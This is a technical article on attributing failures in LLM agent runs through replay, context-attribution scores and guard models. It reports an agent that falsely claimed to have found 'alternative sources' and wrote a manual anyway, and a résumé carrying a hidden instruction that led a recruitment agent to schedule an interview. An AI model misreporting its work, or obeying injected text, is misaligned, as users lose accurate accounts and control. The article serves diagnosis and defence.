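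Recovery rates vary a lot. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 28% of the time, even though they had selected failures that rarely went right when replayed from an early point. They also cite a study in which unguided reruns repaired only 7% of a different set of failures. The rate can also differ between steps of one run. In a refund case from *ReplayRCA*, unchanged reruns succeeded in none of five attempts from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Five attempts per step is a small sample, but these differences are a good reason to start the control from the same step as the test.

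### What counts as a fair replacement

In that refund case, an agent had to work out the compensation owed for late deliveries and email the customer. It failed because the email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Two models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded three times. Another model used the same tool at the same step but with a different order number, and the agent succeeded once. The last model changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded three times with the original refund.

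An investigator who had tested step 34 with only the less useful order number would probably have dismissed the step as a cause. A failed correction is evidence against that correction, but much weaker evidence that the step was harmless.

A replacement step can also include information the agent didn't have. At step 4, the agent knew enough to ask the user which Zhang Wei to pay, but only the user knew it was the trainer. If the investigator may supply that fact, a note naming the trainer would repair the run from any earlier step, and every such step would look decisive. Canale and Soulis therefore allow a single tool call and discard or shorten its free text, so that the diagnosing model can't insert a plan. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks for the smallest correction that doesn't reveal the full solution, though the model writing the correction has seen the solution.

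The number of corrections tried at each step also matters. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model write several small corrections for each step, and holds the step responsible if any one of them turns failure into success. This keeps one badly written correction from deciding the result, but if the hotel agent recovers 10% of the time anyway, five corrections that have no effect would still implicate a step 41% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead lets the same model choose again at the suspected step and measures how the outcomes shift. Because no correction is written, none can leak the answer, but a model that makes the same mistake nearly every time will repeat it, and the step will seem not to matter.

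### Testing a suspicion instead of every step

DoVer treats a judge's diagnosis of the log as a hypothesis and tests it. It first splits the log into attempts wherever the team of agents made a new plan. GPT-4o then picks a suspected step in each attempt and writes a correction to the coordinating agent's plan or to its instructions to another agent. DoVer restores the checkpoint, inserts the correction and runs the team three times.

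A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, GPT-5 checks whether the agents followed the corrected instruction and how many milestones they reached. The hypothesis is partly validated if they followed the instruction in at least two runs and got further than before, and refuted if they followed it but made little or no progress. All other cases are inconclusive.

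| Tasks given to Magentic-One | Corrections tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On a different team of agents, which solved mathematical word problems, 49% of the reruns succeeded.

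Inconclusive cases are often still useful. In one, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a paper. The agent had no tool for jumping there, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the link. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer's corrections solved three cases that had been inconclusive. In a refuted case, by contrast, the judge incorrectly identified a failure to find a data file that the agent had already opened. The agent opened the file again, and the run still failed.

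For comparison, the researchers tried two methods that criticise the final answer and ask for a better one. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This is good evidence for intervening mid-run, but measuring how much the corrections contributed would require restarting the agents mid-run with nothing changed, which neither method does. If each rerun had the 28% chance of recovery that Canale and Soulis measured, at least two out of three would succeed by chance 19% of the time, more often than DoVer validated its hypotheses on the Who&When tasks. Magentic-One may well recover less often on such hard questions. The mathematics result is more doubtful, because that team of agents had solved 91% of the problems at its first attempt and might have solved many of the rest at its second.

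### Training a small model on replayed failures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used replay to produce training data. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general research. For each failed run, the procedure called for DeepSeek-R1 to correct the first action and let the system continue, then do the same for the second, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success became the label. For each successful run, the procedure picked steps at random and spoiled them one at a time until the run failed. The last step spoiled became the label.

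The search through the failed runs has the same weakness as the hotel example, because it uses only one rerun per step, has no control rerun with nothing changed, and stops at the first success. If a rerun succeeds by luck 10% of the time, and ten harmless steps come before the real mistake, the search will stop too early in about two thirds of cases. It is also unclear how closely the researchers followed the procedure. Their published prompts ask the model to choose the mistaken step, or the best step to spoil, instead of going through the steps in order or at random.

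The researchers used the labelled runs to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model reads a run and proposes an agent $\hat{i}$ and a step $\hat{t}$. If its answer is in the required format, it earns the reward

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{t}-t^*)^2}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{i} = i^*]$$

where $i^*$ and $t^*$ are the labels and the last term is 1 if the agent is correct. The step half of the reward falls to 61% of its maximum if the model is one step off and to 14% if it is two steps off. A near miss therefore earns something, which makes it easier for the model to improve gradually.

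Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested the trained model on Who&When without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. It found 37% of the labelled steps on the short logs, up from 6% before training, and 21% on the long ones, up from 3%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the eight general models compared, scored 39% and 19%. The trained model's lead on the long logs is only one log out of 58, so it's fairer to say it roughly matched a much larger model. That is still impressive and would make diagnosis much cheaper.

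The trained model had a clearer lead on test runs from its own dataset. In mathematics runs, for example, it found 58% of the labelled steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 46%. But the same procedure produced both these labels and the trained model's training data, so any bias in the procedure would favour that model.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

An easier experiment to set up is to run the whole task again several times and see what the failures have in common. Software engineers do something similar when they look for lines of code that failing tests execute more often than passing ones. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* with a system called FAMAS, which repeats each failed task 20 times from the beginning. A language model reduces the logs to a list of actions and their results, and groups those that mean the same thing.

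FAMAS then scores each action. Let $n_{cf}$ be the number of failed runs that contain the action, $n_{uf}$ the number of failed runs without it, and $n_{cs}$ the number of successful runs that contain it. The basic score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{uf}} + \frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{cs}}\right)$$

The first fraction is high if most failed runs contain the action, and the second is high if most runs containing it failed. Suppose 14 of 21 runs fail, and a badly worded search appears in 12 of the failures and one of the successes. Its score is 0.89. An opening plan that appears in all 21 runs still scores 0.83, although its presence doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. FAMAS therefore adds weights for how often an action recurs within the failed run and across all runs, and for how typical it is of the agent that performs it. FAMAS found the labelled action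 in 39 of the 184 Who&When logs without the weights, and in 54 (29%) with them.

FAMAS was right 41% of the time on the long logs and 24% on the short ones. *DoVer* gave GPT-4o the correct answers and numbered the steps in each log, and the model found 21% of the labelled steps in the long logs and 40% in the short ones. FAMAS therefore did much better than GPT-4o on long logs and worse on short ones. However, its target is somewhat easier, because it groups similar actions together, so one correct answer can cover several steps.

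FAMAS took about four hours to diagnose a long log. Using five reruns instead of 20 reduced the number of correct answers from 54 to about 46, which may be worth the time saved. A more basic limit is that FAMAS finds only correlations, because it reruns the task without changing any step. If an agent tends to search again after it has already gone wrong, the second search will appear mostly in failed runs and look like a cause, although it was an attempt to recover. If every run fails, there are no successes to compare with, and whatever the failures share will score highly.

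### The cost of going back

Testing every step of a run is expensive. With $n$ steps, $k$ reruns with the change and $k$ without it, and continuations that last about $n/2$ steps on average, the agent has to take

$$n \times 2k \times \frac{n}{2} = kn^2$$

steps. For a run of 50 steps and 20 reruns of each kind, that comes to 50,000 steps, or a thousand complete runs. DoVer needs only about eight to twelve partial reruns per failure because it tests only the steps that the judge suspects. Canale and Soulis kept costs down by using small models as the agents.

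*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes another way to avoid most of the computation in a full rerun, which is to edit the context at a single decision point and test only that decision. The paper avoids full reruns partly because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. However, this test can only show that the agent would have decided differently at that point, and a different decision may still lead to failure.

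Some actions can't be repeated outside a simulation. An investigator can't send twenty real refunds to find out which was a mistake, or take back an email that a customer has read. In a simulation, someone has to make up the responses to the agent's actions. If a question to the user replaces the Zhang Wei payment, the investigator must write the user's answer, and the success of the rerun depends on that answer. Websites also change between runs. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), Who&When Pro reuses stored tool results, which solves the problem only until the changed agent requests something that the original didn't. The paper also does not treat matching observations as evidence that a repair would work.

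Canale and Soulis point out that their method needs only an environment that software can restore and an automatic check of the outcome, so it should also work with databases and virtual machines. They haven't demonstrated this, and their results come from one simulated shop.

### Two errors, and repairs that miss the cause

When a run contains two errors that did similar damage, replay can make only the earlier one look responsible, simply because of their order. In the run where the agent misread one invoice at step 2 and another at step 5, an investigator who corrects step 2 and lets the agent continue will have it read the second invoice again. If it misreads that invoice half the time, the corrected run succeeds half the time, and step 2 looks responsible. Correcting only step 5 leaves the first misreading in place, so the total is always wrong and step 5 seems to have had no effect.

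Correcting both steps together could help, but a run of 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs to consider. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among interacting steps, though it was validated on synthetic cases whose causes the researchers already knew. Canale and Soulis found 5 failures, out of 62, that none of the thirteen models could repair with a single action, and they suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

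A repair can also succeed without correcting the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, but so would entering the right amount at step 40, and their replay score counts either as a success. They argue that an operator mainly needs a correction that works, and that anyone studying why agents fail will need labels as well. That is reasonable for rescuing one run, but the skipped policy is the more useful finding for a developer who wants to prevent the next wrong refund, and the score doesn't distinguish it from the error at step 40.

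Some of their other cases show that a successful repair may require little. In 17 failures, the agent had never opened an image it needed. Models that can't process images did well on the image tasks, probably because they only had to tell the agent to look. Across all 62 failures, the best model raised the agent's success rate by 51 points and the weakest by 32, but the sample was too small to rank the models. When the researchers gave one model the same failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time, so a developer shouldn't rely too heavily on a single diagnosis even if the model's average score is good.

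### Inserted faults and natural ones

An experimenter who plants a fault knows which step changed, but not necessarily whether the change caused the failure. Suppose an agent normally completes a task 80% of the time. After a harmless change to one step, it will still fail 20% of the time, and AgenTracer's procedure would record the change in those failed runs as the decisive error. The remedy, as for natural failures, is to run the agent again from that step with nothing changed.

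A properly controlled insertion shows that a particular fault at a particular step can make the run fail, but not how often agents make that mistake themselves. AgenTracer prompts for specific changes that will break the result, such as making a function return nothing, and natural errors may be much subtler. Xu and Gao found that planted errors can also have recognisable wording.

An agent's own mistakes and planted faults also have different causes. Ge and colleagues built FAMAS on the observation that agents often make the same mistakes when they repeat a task. An agent that ignores refund policies will probably ignore them again because the habit remains. An agent with a planted fault was working well until someone interfered, so it may notice the problem and recover when the first agent would not. Planted faults are therefore better for testing whether a method can find the faulty step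 than whether it can explain the agent's behaviour.

Who&When contains natural failures, so AgenTracer's scores on it are evidence that some of the skill carries over. But AgenTracer's training data mixed planted faults with natural failures, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not report separate results for the two, so we can't tell which kind improved the model more.

Collecting natural failures that repeat reliably takes many attempts. Canale and Soulis needed 792 first attempts to obtain their 62. When they tried a stronger agent on 210 attempts, only three of its failures recurred in repeated attempts. When they replayed each of the three runs unchanged, the agent succeeded more often than not.

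## Measuring which parts of the context drove an action

Qian and colleagues measure how much each part of the history raised the probability of one recorded action. Unlike replay, which changes a step and lets the agent continue, their method leaves the run unchanged and doesn't run any tools again, so an investigator can examine a payment without sending another.

### Scoring an action against a growing history

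Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An investigator can therefore give the model a context $C$ and a fixed action $a$, made up of the tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, and compute how likely the model was to write exactly that action:

$$\log p_\theta(a \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_k \mid C, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

The result is 0 if the model is certain to write the action and becomes more negative as the action becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a rise of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

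In the first stage of the method, Qian and colleagues cut the trajectory into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one for each observation or action. They reveal the components to the model in order and score the same recorded action after each one:

$$\psi_i = \log p_\theta(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

The temporal gain $g_i$ is positive if component $i$ made the action more likely and negative if it made the action less likely.

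The payment to the coworker called Zhang Wei shows how to read the gains. The log-probabilities here are invented.

| Last piece revealed | Log-probability of the payment | Gain | Probability of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | −9.0 | | 1 in 8,100 |
| The search call | −8.1 | 0.9 | 1 in 3,300 |
| The three contacts | −6.0 | 2.1 | 1 in 400 |
| The reasoning that the user "most likely" means a coworker | −0.7 | 5.3 | 1 in 2 |

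The gains add up to 8.3, the full rise from −9.0 to −0.7. Most of the rise comes from the reasoning, which makes the payment about 200 times as likely. This fits the view that the agent went wrong by guessing.

The contact list makes the payment about eight times as likely, partly because the payment call contains the coworker's contact number. The model was very unlikely to write that number before the search tool returned it. An accurate tool result can therefore have a large gain only because the action needed information from it.

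The starting score of −9.0 reflects both the choice of recipient and the early stage of the run. Right after the request, a sensible agent would search for the contact, so a payment to anyone is unlikely at that point.

Even the large gain for the reasoning is less informative than it looks. Once a model has written that it will pay the coworker, the payment is very likely to follow, so the last piece of reasoning before an action will often have a high gain. To find out what led to the guess, a developer has to make the guess the target and score it against the earlier history. The method allows this because Qian and colleagues count reasoning as an action. The second analysis might show, for example, that the model favoured the coworker because that contact came first in the list.

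### How order and repetition change the gains

Each component's gain depends on what the model has already seen. If two passages contain the same information, the first gets most of the credit. For example, if the agent's memory had already recorded that the user always pays the coworker, the later reasoning would add little, even if it would have been enough to produce the payment without the memory.

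When two passages matter only in combination, most of the measured effect appears at the later one. Suppose the assumption about the coworker had come from a note that the agent read before it saw the contact list. Without the contact number, the note might raise the log-probability only from −8.1 to −7.9. The contact list would then raise it to −0.7.

| What the agent reads first | Gain of the contact list | Gain of the assumption |
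|---|---|---|
| The contact list | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| The assumption | 7.2 | 0.2 |

The total is 7.4 in both cases, but the main cause appears to have changed. Qian and colleagues argue that attribution for agents must follow the order in which information arrived. This is reasonable for describing how one run unfolded, but a large gain may come from a pair of passages together, which matters to a developer planning a repair.

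*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of what influences agents' tool calls, includes an analysis that doesn't depend on order. It scores the action with every possible subset of the evidence in the context. If $v(Z)$ is the score when the model sees only the evidence in $Z$, the joint effect of two pieces $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A,B) = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

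where $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with neither piece. This is the two-piece case of what game theorists call a Harsanyi interaction. For the contact list and the assumption, it comes to $-0.7 + 6.0 + 7.9 - 8.1 = 5.1$. The list contributes 2.1 alone, the assumption contributes 0.2, and the remaining 5.1 appears only when the model has both. The Shapley value would divide the joint part equally, giving 4.65 to the list and 2.75 to the assumption.

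The study divides the evidence in each task into eight pieces, so it has to score only 256 subsets. A trajectory with 50 components has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Revealing the components once, in order, takes much less computation, but the results depend on that order.

### Finding the sentence

An influential component may be a long web page, and the developer needs to know which sentence mattered. In the second stage, Qian and colleagues take the components with the largest gains and test each sentence $s$ in two ways. Writing $C_{\le i}$ for the history up to and including component $i$, they define

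$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p_\theta(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p_\theta(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p_\theta(a \mid s) - \log p_\theta(a \mid C_{\le i})$$

Drop is the support that the action loses when the investigator deletes the sentence. Hold compares the support from the sentence alone with the support from the full history. The final score, $\phi(s)$, is their sum, in which the full-history term cancels:

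$$\phi(s) = \log p_\theta(a \mid s) - \log p_\theta(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

A sentence therefore scores highly if it supports the action well by itself and the rest of the history supports it poorly.

*AgentDoG* uses both stages, but the reference term in its printed formula for Hold is the history before step $i$, whereas the original uses the history including that step. This may be a misprint. As printed, the formula adds the step's own gain to the score of every sentence in that step. This doesn't affect the ranking within a step, but it can change how sentences from different steps compare.

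The reasoning before the payment shows why Drop alone may not be enough. The agent first guessed that the user was probably paying a coworker, then wrote that it would assume the recipient was the Zhang Wei on the product team. If either sentence is removed, the other largely makes up for it. With the full history, the log-probability is −0.7 (again an invented number).

| Sentence in the reasoning | Log-probability without it | Log-probability from it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
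|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user did not specify which one | −0.6 | −12.0 | −0.1 | −11.3 | −11.4 |
| The user probably means a coworker | −1.0 | −7.0 | 0.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| The agent will assume it is the product-team contact | −1.2 | −6.5 | 0.5 | −5.8 | −5.3 |

The Drop scores are all close to zero, although deleting the last two sentences together would remove most of the reasoning's effect. Hold separates those two sentences from the first much more clearly. The sums are negative because no single sentence contains the contact number, but only the ranking matters. Hold is also biased towards sentences that resemble the action. Here it ranks the announcement of the choice above the guess behind it, even though the developer needs to correct the guess.

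Qian and colleagues took the idea of deleting text and measuring the loss of probability partly from *ContextCite* (2024), which traces a model's statements back to passages in its context. ContextCite deletes many passages at once. As *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on making such methods cheaper, explains, it draws random combinations of passages to keep and computes the probability $p$ of the response for each combination. It then fits a linear model:

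$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if passage $j$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_j$ is the passage's attribution score. Lasso, the fitting procedure, pushes the weights of unimportant passages to zero, so ContextCite needs fewer combinations when only a few passages matter. This is often the case when a model summarises a news article or answers a factual question. Some combinations leave out both sentences in a pair that repeat each other, so ContextCite can detect an effect that deleting one sentence at a time would miss.

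The two-stage method takes little computation compared with replay. A run of 50 steps, each with an action and a result, has about 100 components to score. If the investigator tests 20 sentences in each of three components, the second stage adds about 120 scores. Testing every step of the same run by replay would take about 50,000 agent steps.

### The evidence from eight runs

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. They designed seven of the cases and took the eighth from GAIA. The agent behaved properly in four runs and did something questionable in the other four. The eight runs do not include the unrequested refund that they use to motivate the method. They used the same Llama model for scoring, so the scores describe the model that took the actions.

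In one run, a family's financial assistant had instructions to discourage expensive purchases but recommended a $1,000 chair. The user had earlier ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and reported that the purchase had paid off. That report had the largest gain, and its top-ranked sentence was about earning back $800 from freelance video editing. The assistant's instructions had not changed, so a developer who checked only those could easily miss what changed its behavior.

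In another run, an agent failed to find a report that the user wanted turned into a training manual. It claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The record of failed searches already made that claim doubtful. The user's request, which named the report and described its three main ideas, had the largest gain. This suggests that the agent had expanded the request into a manual.

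In two of the well-behaved runs, the method gave the highest influence score to the agent's own restatement of something the user had reported. A delivery agent moved a package from the front door to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm, and the top-scoring component was the agent's later memory update, which recorded heavy rain and a high risk level. A fitness coach recommended gentle exercise after the user reported a knee injury, and the agent's earlier reply about the injury scored highest. An investigator who looked only at the top component in either run would have missed the user's original report.

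The explanation of the GAIA run is less convincing. The agent had to identify the country of an article in a library search engine and wrongly answered Belarus. The first set of search results had the largest gain, and the top-scoring sentences contained the word "Belarusian", which is a plausible source of the error. But sentences in which the agent wrote that it still didn't know the country also scored highly. Qian and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent was aware of its uncertainty, but that the early search result outweighed it. Under their formula, however, a high score means that a sentence favoured the answer. Perhaps the repeated statements of uncertainty made the model more likely to stop searching and name some country.

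To compare ways of scoring sentences, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. They kept only the sentences that all five marked. They then checked how often each method ranked at least one of these in its top one, three or five.

| Method | In the top 1 | In the top 3 | In the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 94% | 100% | 100% |
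| Deleting one sentence at a time | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| ContextCite | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Saliency | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Saliency uses gradients to measure how sensitive the action's probability is to small changes in the model's numerical representation of each token. It ran out of memory on long runs, so its figures cover fewer cases.

The first-column percentages for Drop plus Hold and ContextCite match 17 and 15 successes out of 18, so the difference may be only two components, which is too few to show that one method is better. The top-five test is also easy to pass when a component has only a few sentences, and the comparison includes no random ranking as a baseline.

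A larger problem is that the annotators marked what looked influential to them, so the table shows how often the methods agree with people about plausible causes. If a model had reacted to a sentence that nobody suspected, a method that correctly identified that sentence would be marked wrong. The test also covers only sentences inside components that the first stage had already selected, so it doesn't check that selection. Qian and colleagues still cite the results as evidence that their framework precisely finds the important components.

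Replay could be a better test. An experimenter could delete the highest-scoring sentence, let the agent choose again many times and count how often the action changed, then do the same with a random sentence as a control.

### When a guard model does the scoring

*AgentDoG* applies the method with AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter guard model (a language model trained or prompted to serve as a guardrail). When it scores another agent's run, the formulas measure what would make the guard model more likely to write the agent's action, which may differ from what the agent responded to.

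In the first of the paper's three cases, a recruitment agent opened a job applicant's résumé and scheduled an interview. The applicant had hidden an instruction in the text to ignore the previous content and treat the record as validated. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The hidden instruction received the highest scores, above the ordinary details about the applicant. This narrows the search from a whole document to one passage. A developer could confirm the result by deleting that passage and having the original agent decide again.

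In the second case, an agent recommended buying a company's stock after reading a sarcastic customer comment. The comment included the phrases "Absolute genius" and "Fantastic update", but complained that customers were paying more for fewer features. The praise scored highly, well above the complaint. *AgentDoG* concludes that shallow positive keywords drove the agent's decision.

The recommendation suggests that the agent missed the sarcasm, but the ranking adds little support, because the complaint could rank below the praise either way. Deleting the complaint would hardly affect the probability of buying if a model missed the sarcasm, giving a Drop score near zero, but would raise that probability if the model understood it, giving a negative score. An investigator would need the sign and size of the score to distinguish the two cases, preferably from the model that made the recommendation.

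The third case is the payment to Zhang Wei. *AgentDoG* compares its guard model with the guard's base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

| Step | Gain, AgentDoG | Gain, base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 0.6667 | 0.5841 |
| 2. Contact search | 0.7253 | 0.5494 |
| 3. Three contacts returned | 0.6541 | 0.9651 |
| 4. Guess and payment | 0.3983 | −0.2645 |
| 5. Report of success | −0.3096 | −0.1977 |

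The paper treats steps 2 and 3 as background that both models identified, then compares the next step in each ranking. This is step 4, where the agent guessed, for AgentDoG and step 5, the report that the payment had gone through, for the base model. The researchers take this difference as evidence that safety training improved the model's understanding of what drives an agent's actions.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Step 4 ranks fourth for AgentDoG, or third if we leave out the user's request. The base model's scores for steps 4 and 5 differ by only 0.07, and both are negative, which means neither step made the target action more likely for that model. It is therefore misleading to say that the base model attributed the decision to the success report. The clearer difference is that step 4 raised the target action's probability for AgentDoG and lowered it for the base model,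 but this is a single case.

It is also doubtful that the payment was the target. The success report appeared only after the agent had paid, so it can't have influenced the payment. If the report receives a score, the target must come later, and the only later action is the closing message telling the user that the packet had been sent. The report is good evidence for that message, so a high score would have been right, and AgentDoG's negative score needs explaining. To explain the payment, the researchers would have to make the payment call the target and score only the text before it.

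The disagreement about step 4 shows the difficulty of using a guard model. Both models scored the same run, so at least one was scoring another model's action. They share a design and differ only in their training, yet they disagree about whether the step made the target more or less likely. An agent built on an unrelated model could differ from both. AttriBoT offers more general evidence, since smaller stand-in models in its experiments gave attributions less faithful to the target model's.

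Safety training could also make a guard model more sensitive to steps that look faulty, which may help it point out the unsupported guess to someone reviewing a run. But a score that reflects this training is closer to a judge's opinion than to a measurement of the agent.

### Separating the tool from its arguments

A single score for a payment call combines several decisions. The agent chose a payment tool, an amount and a recipient, and the user had asked for the first two. The provenance study separates such decisions by scoring the name of the tool and the value of each argument as different targets. For a target made up of tokens with probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_m$, its score is

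$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left[\log q_t - \log(1 - q_t)\right]$$

These are log-odds, which still change noticeably when the model is almost certain. If the probability of a one-token target rises from 98% to 99%, its log-probability rises by only 0.01, but its log-odds rise by 0.70.

For the Zhang Wei payment, separate scores would probably show that the request supported the tool and the amount, and that the agent's guess led it to choose the coworker's number from the three available. A developer would then know that the agent chose a suitable tool but the wrong recipient. The method of Qian and colleagues could also score these parts separately with little extra computation, because the log-probability of an action is already a sum over its tokens.

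The study also examines whether the rules allowed a piece of evidence to determine the decision. In its main example, a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice. The context contains her address from a trusted directory, an outdated address from memory and an untrusted note naming someone else. The outdated address is relevant to the task, but the application's rules don't allow the agent to use it to determine where the contract goes. An attribution score can't show this, because permission depends on the rules, not the model's probabilities.

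Evidence without permission may also have an effect that deletion doesn't reveal. If the trusted directory outweighs the old address, deleting the old address changes nothing. On a day when the directory is unavailable, the same old address might decide where the contract goes. The researchers therefore compared the action the model wrote under three conditions:

1. The model has all the evidence.
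2. The model loses a piece of valid evidence but keeps the competing evidence that it has no permission to use.
3. The model loses that valid evidence and the unauthorised competing evidence as well.

In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was correct in the first and third conditions but wrong in the second. This suggests that the unauthorised evidence misled the model once the valid evidence was gone. However, the third condition removes all the unauthorised evidence at once, so it doesn't identify which piece was responsible.

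In a separate test, the researchers changed only the label on a statement, from a trusted source to an untrusted one. This changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct answer, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct answer. The models' actions therefore depended somewhat on the source, but untrusted evidence could still affect them.

The study covers 450 next-action tasks and several families of open models. The tasks deliberately contain conflicting evidence, so the percentages don't measure how often deployed agents make these mistakes. A line of text also marks each source as trusted or untrusted, which is simpler than tracking where information came from in a real system.

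A diagnostic guardrail could combine the two kinds of information. The developer would list which sources are allowed to determine each argument of a tool call, and the attribution scores would show which sources had influenced it. In the payment to Zhang Wei, the rule might allow only the user to choose among several matching contacts. A high score for the agent's own guess would then be evidence of a violation, even if the coworker turned out to be the right person.

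### Closed models and internal activations

All of these scores require the probability that the model assigns to text the investigator supplies. A developer can compute this probability for an open model such as Llama, but companies that sell access to closed models may not provide it.

Another method is to edit the context, have the agent choose again many times and count how often it takes the same action. This works when the edit changes the action's probability by a large amount. If the payment to the coworker occurs in half of the samples with the guess and one in 400 without it, 20 samples of each will almost certainly show the difference. But 20 samples can't separate a probability of 1 in 400 from 1 in 3,300, since both will usually produce no payments. Sampling can therefore identify a decisive sentence near the action but can't reproduce the gains from early in the run. *AttriGuard*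 (2026) defends agents against indirect prompt injection by using causal attribution to check whether outside text caused a tool call.

With an open model, a developer can also examine activations, the numbers the model computes in its successive layers as it processes text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) examines activations just before an agent acts, using the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers leave out the text the model writes at the current step, so the measurement can't simply reflect an answer already stated there. They average the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma.

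A sparse autoencoder then converts each average into a list of features. This separate network is trained to describe activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers monitor the agent's tool decisions with probes, which are simple models trained to make predictions from the features.

The Zhang Wei record doesn't show whether the ambiguity the agent noted affected its choice, and such a probe could help answer that. Developers could train one to detect unresolved ambiguity, then check whether the model still represented the ambiguity just before it paid.

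A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model used it. Averaging over the last 32 tokens also doesn't reveal which earlier passage the information came from. To establish a cause, the developer would have to change the relevant feature and see whether the action changed, or combine the probe with deletion tests on the context.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts more emphasis on written explanations than its predecessor, *AgentDoG*. It drops the earlier paper's section on attribution and lists a judgment rationale, meaning a written reason for the verdict, as a capability that version 1.0 lacked. A written reason is easier for a developer to read than a table of log-probabilities and can state which rule the agent broke, but it is again a judgment from reading the record.

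## Classifying the cause: guard models that diagnose

A written rationale can describe any mistake, but developers comparing thousands of runs need the same mistake to have the same name each time. The guard model AgentDoG therefore reads a completed run and, if the run is unsafe, gives it one label from each of three fixed lists.

### Three questions about one run

The labels cover the risk source, which is where the danger entered the run; the failure mode, which is how the agent went wrong; and the real-world harm, which is the damage that resulted. *AgentDoG* lists 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm, for 1,120 possible combinations.

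The paper criticises earlier taxonomies for listing prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives. An injected instruction can lead an agent to open an account it has no right to open. That run belongs in both categories, so two annotators who agree on everything that happened could still choose different labels. With separate lists for sources and results, both can record the injection as the source and the access as its result.

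The line between behaviour and damage is less clear. *AgentDoG* describes unauthorised access as a real-world harm in its introduction, but as part of the agent's behaviour in the next section. It classifies "unauthorised information disclosure" as a failure mode and "privacy and confidentiality harm" as a harm, though the first will nearly always cause the second. The paper calls the three dimensions orthogonal, but in practice one label often makes another easy to guess.

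The sources fall into four groups:

- **User input:** malicious instructions, and hidden commands inside an otherwise innocent request.
- **The environment:** indirect prompt injection, and information that is simply wrong or out of date.
- **Tools:** a tampered tool description, a malicious tool, and corrupted tool output.
- **The agent itself:** one label for all of its own failures, such as hallucination and faulty reasoning.

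None of these labels fits an innocent but ambiguous request, like the one to pay Zhang Wei. An annotator would probably label the cause as the agent's own failure, which at least points to something the developer can change.

### Where plan, tool and context errors go

The failure modes cover the three kinds of error unevenly.

| Kind of error | Failure modes that name it |
|---|---|
| Plan | Flawed planning or reasoning |
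| Tool selection and use | Wrong parameters; choosing a malicious tool; using a harmless tool in the wrong context; failing to validate a tool's output |
| Misread context | None of its own |

An annotator has to put a misreading under whichever label fits its details. Misinterpreting what the user wants counts as flawed planning, and trusting a misleading search result counts as failing to validate a tool's output. If an agent loses track of an instruction and skips a required step, the label is "procedural deviation or inaction". If it passes a misreading on to the user, the label could be "inaccurate, misleading or unverified information". A developer therefore can't count one label to find out how often an agent misreads its context. The TRAIL dataset, by contrast, has a separate type for context handling failures.

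Three more failure modes describe behaviour: acting without confirmation or with excessive privileges, interacting with unsafe code or websites, and wasting resources. The remaining labels describe harmful output, such as malicious code or disclosed secrets. These output labels give little information about the cause. An agent that gives a patient the wrong dose gets the label for inaccurate information whether it misread a document, searched the wrong database or invented the number.

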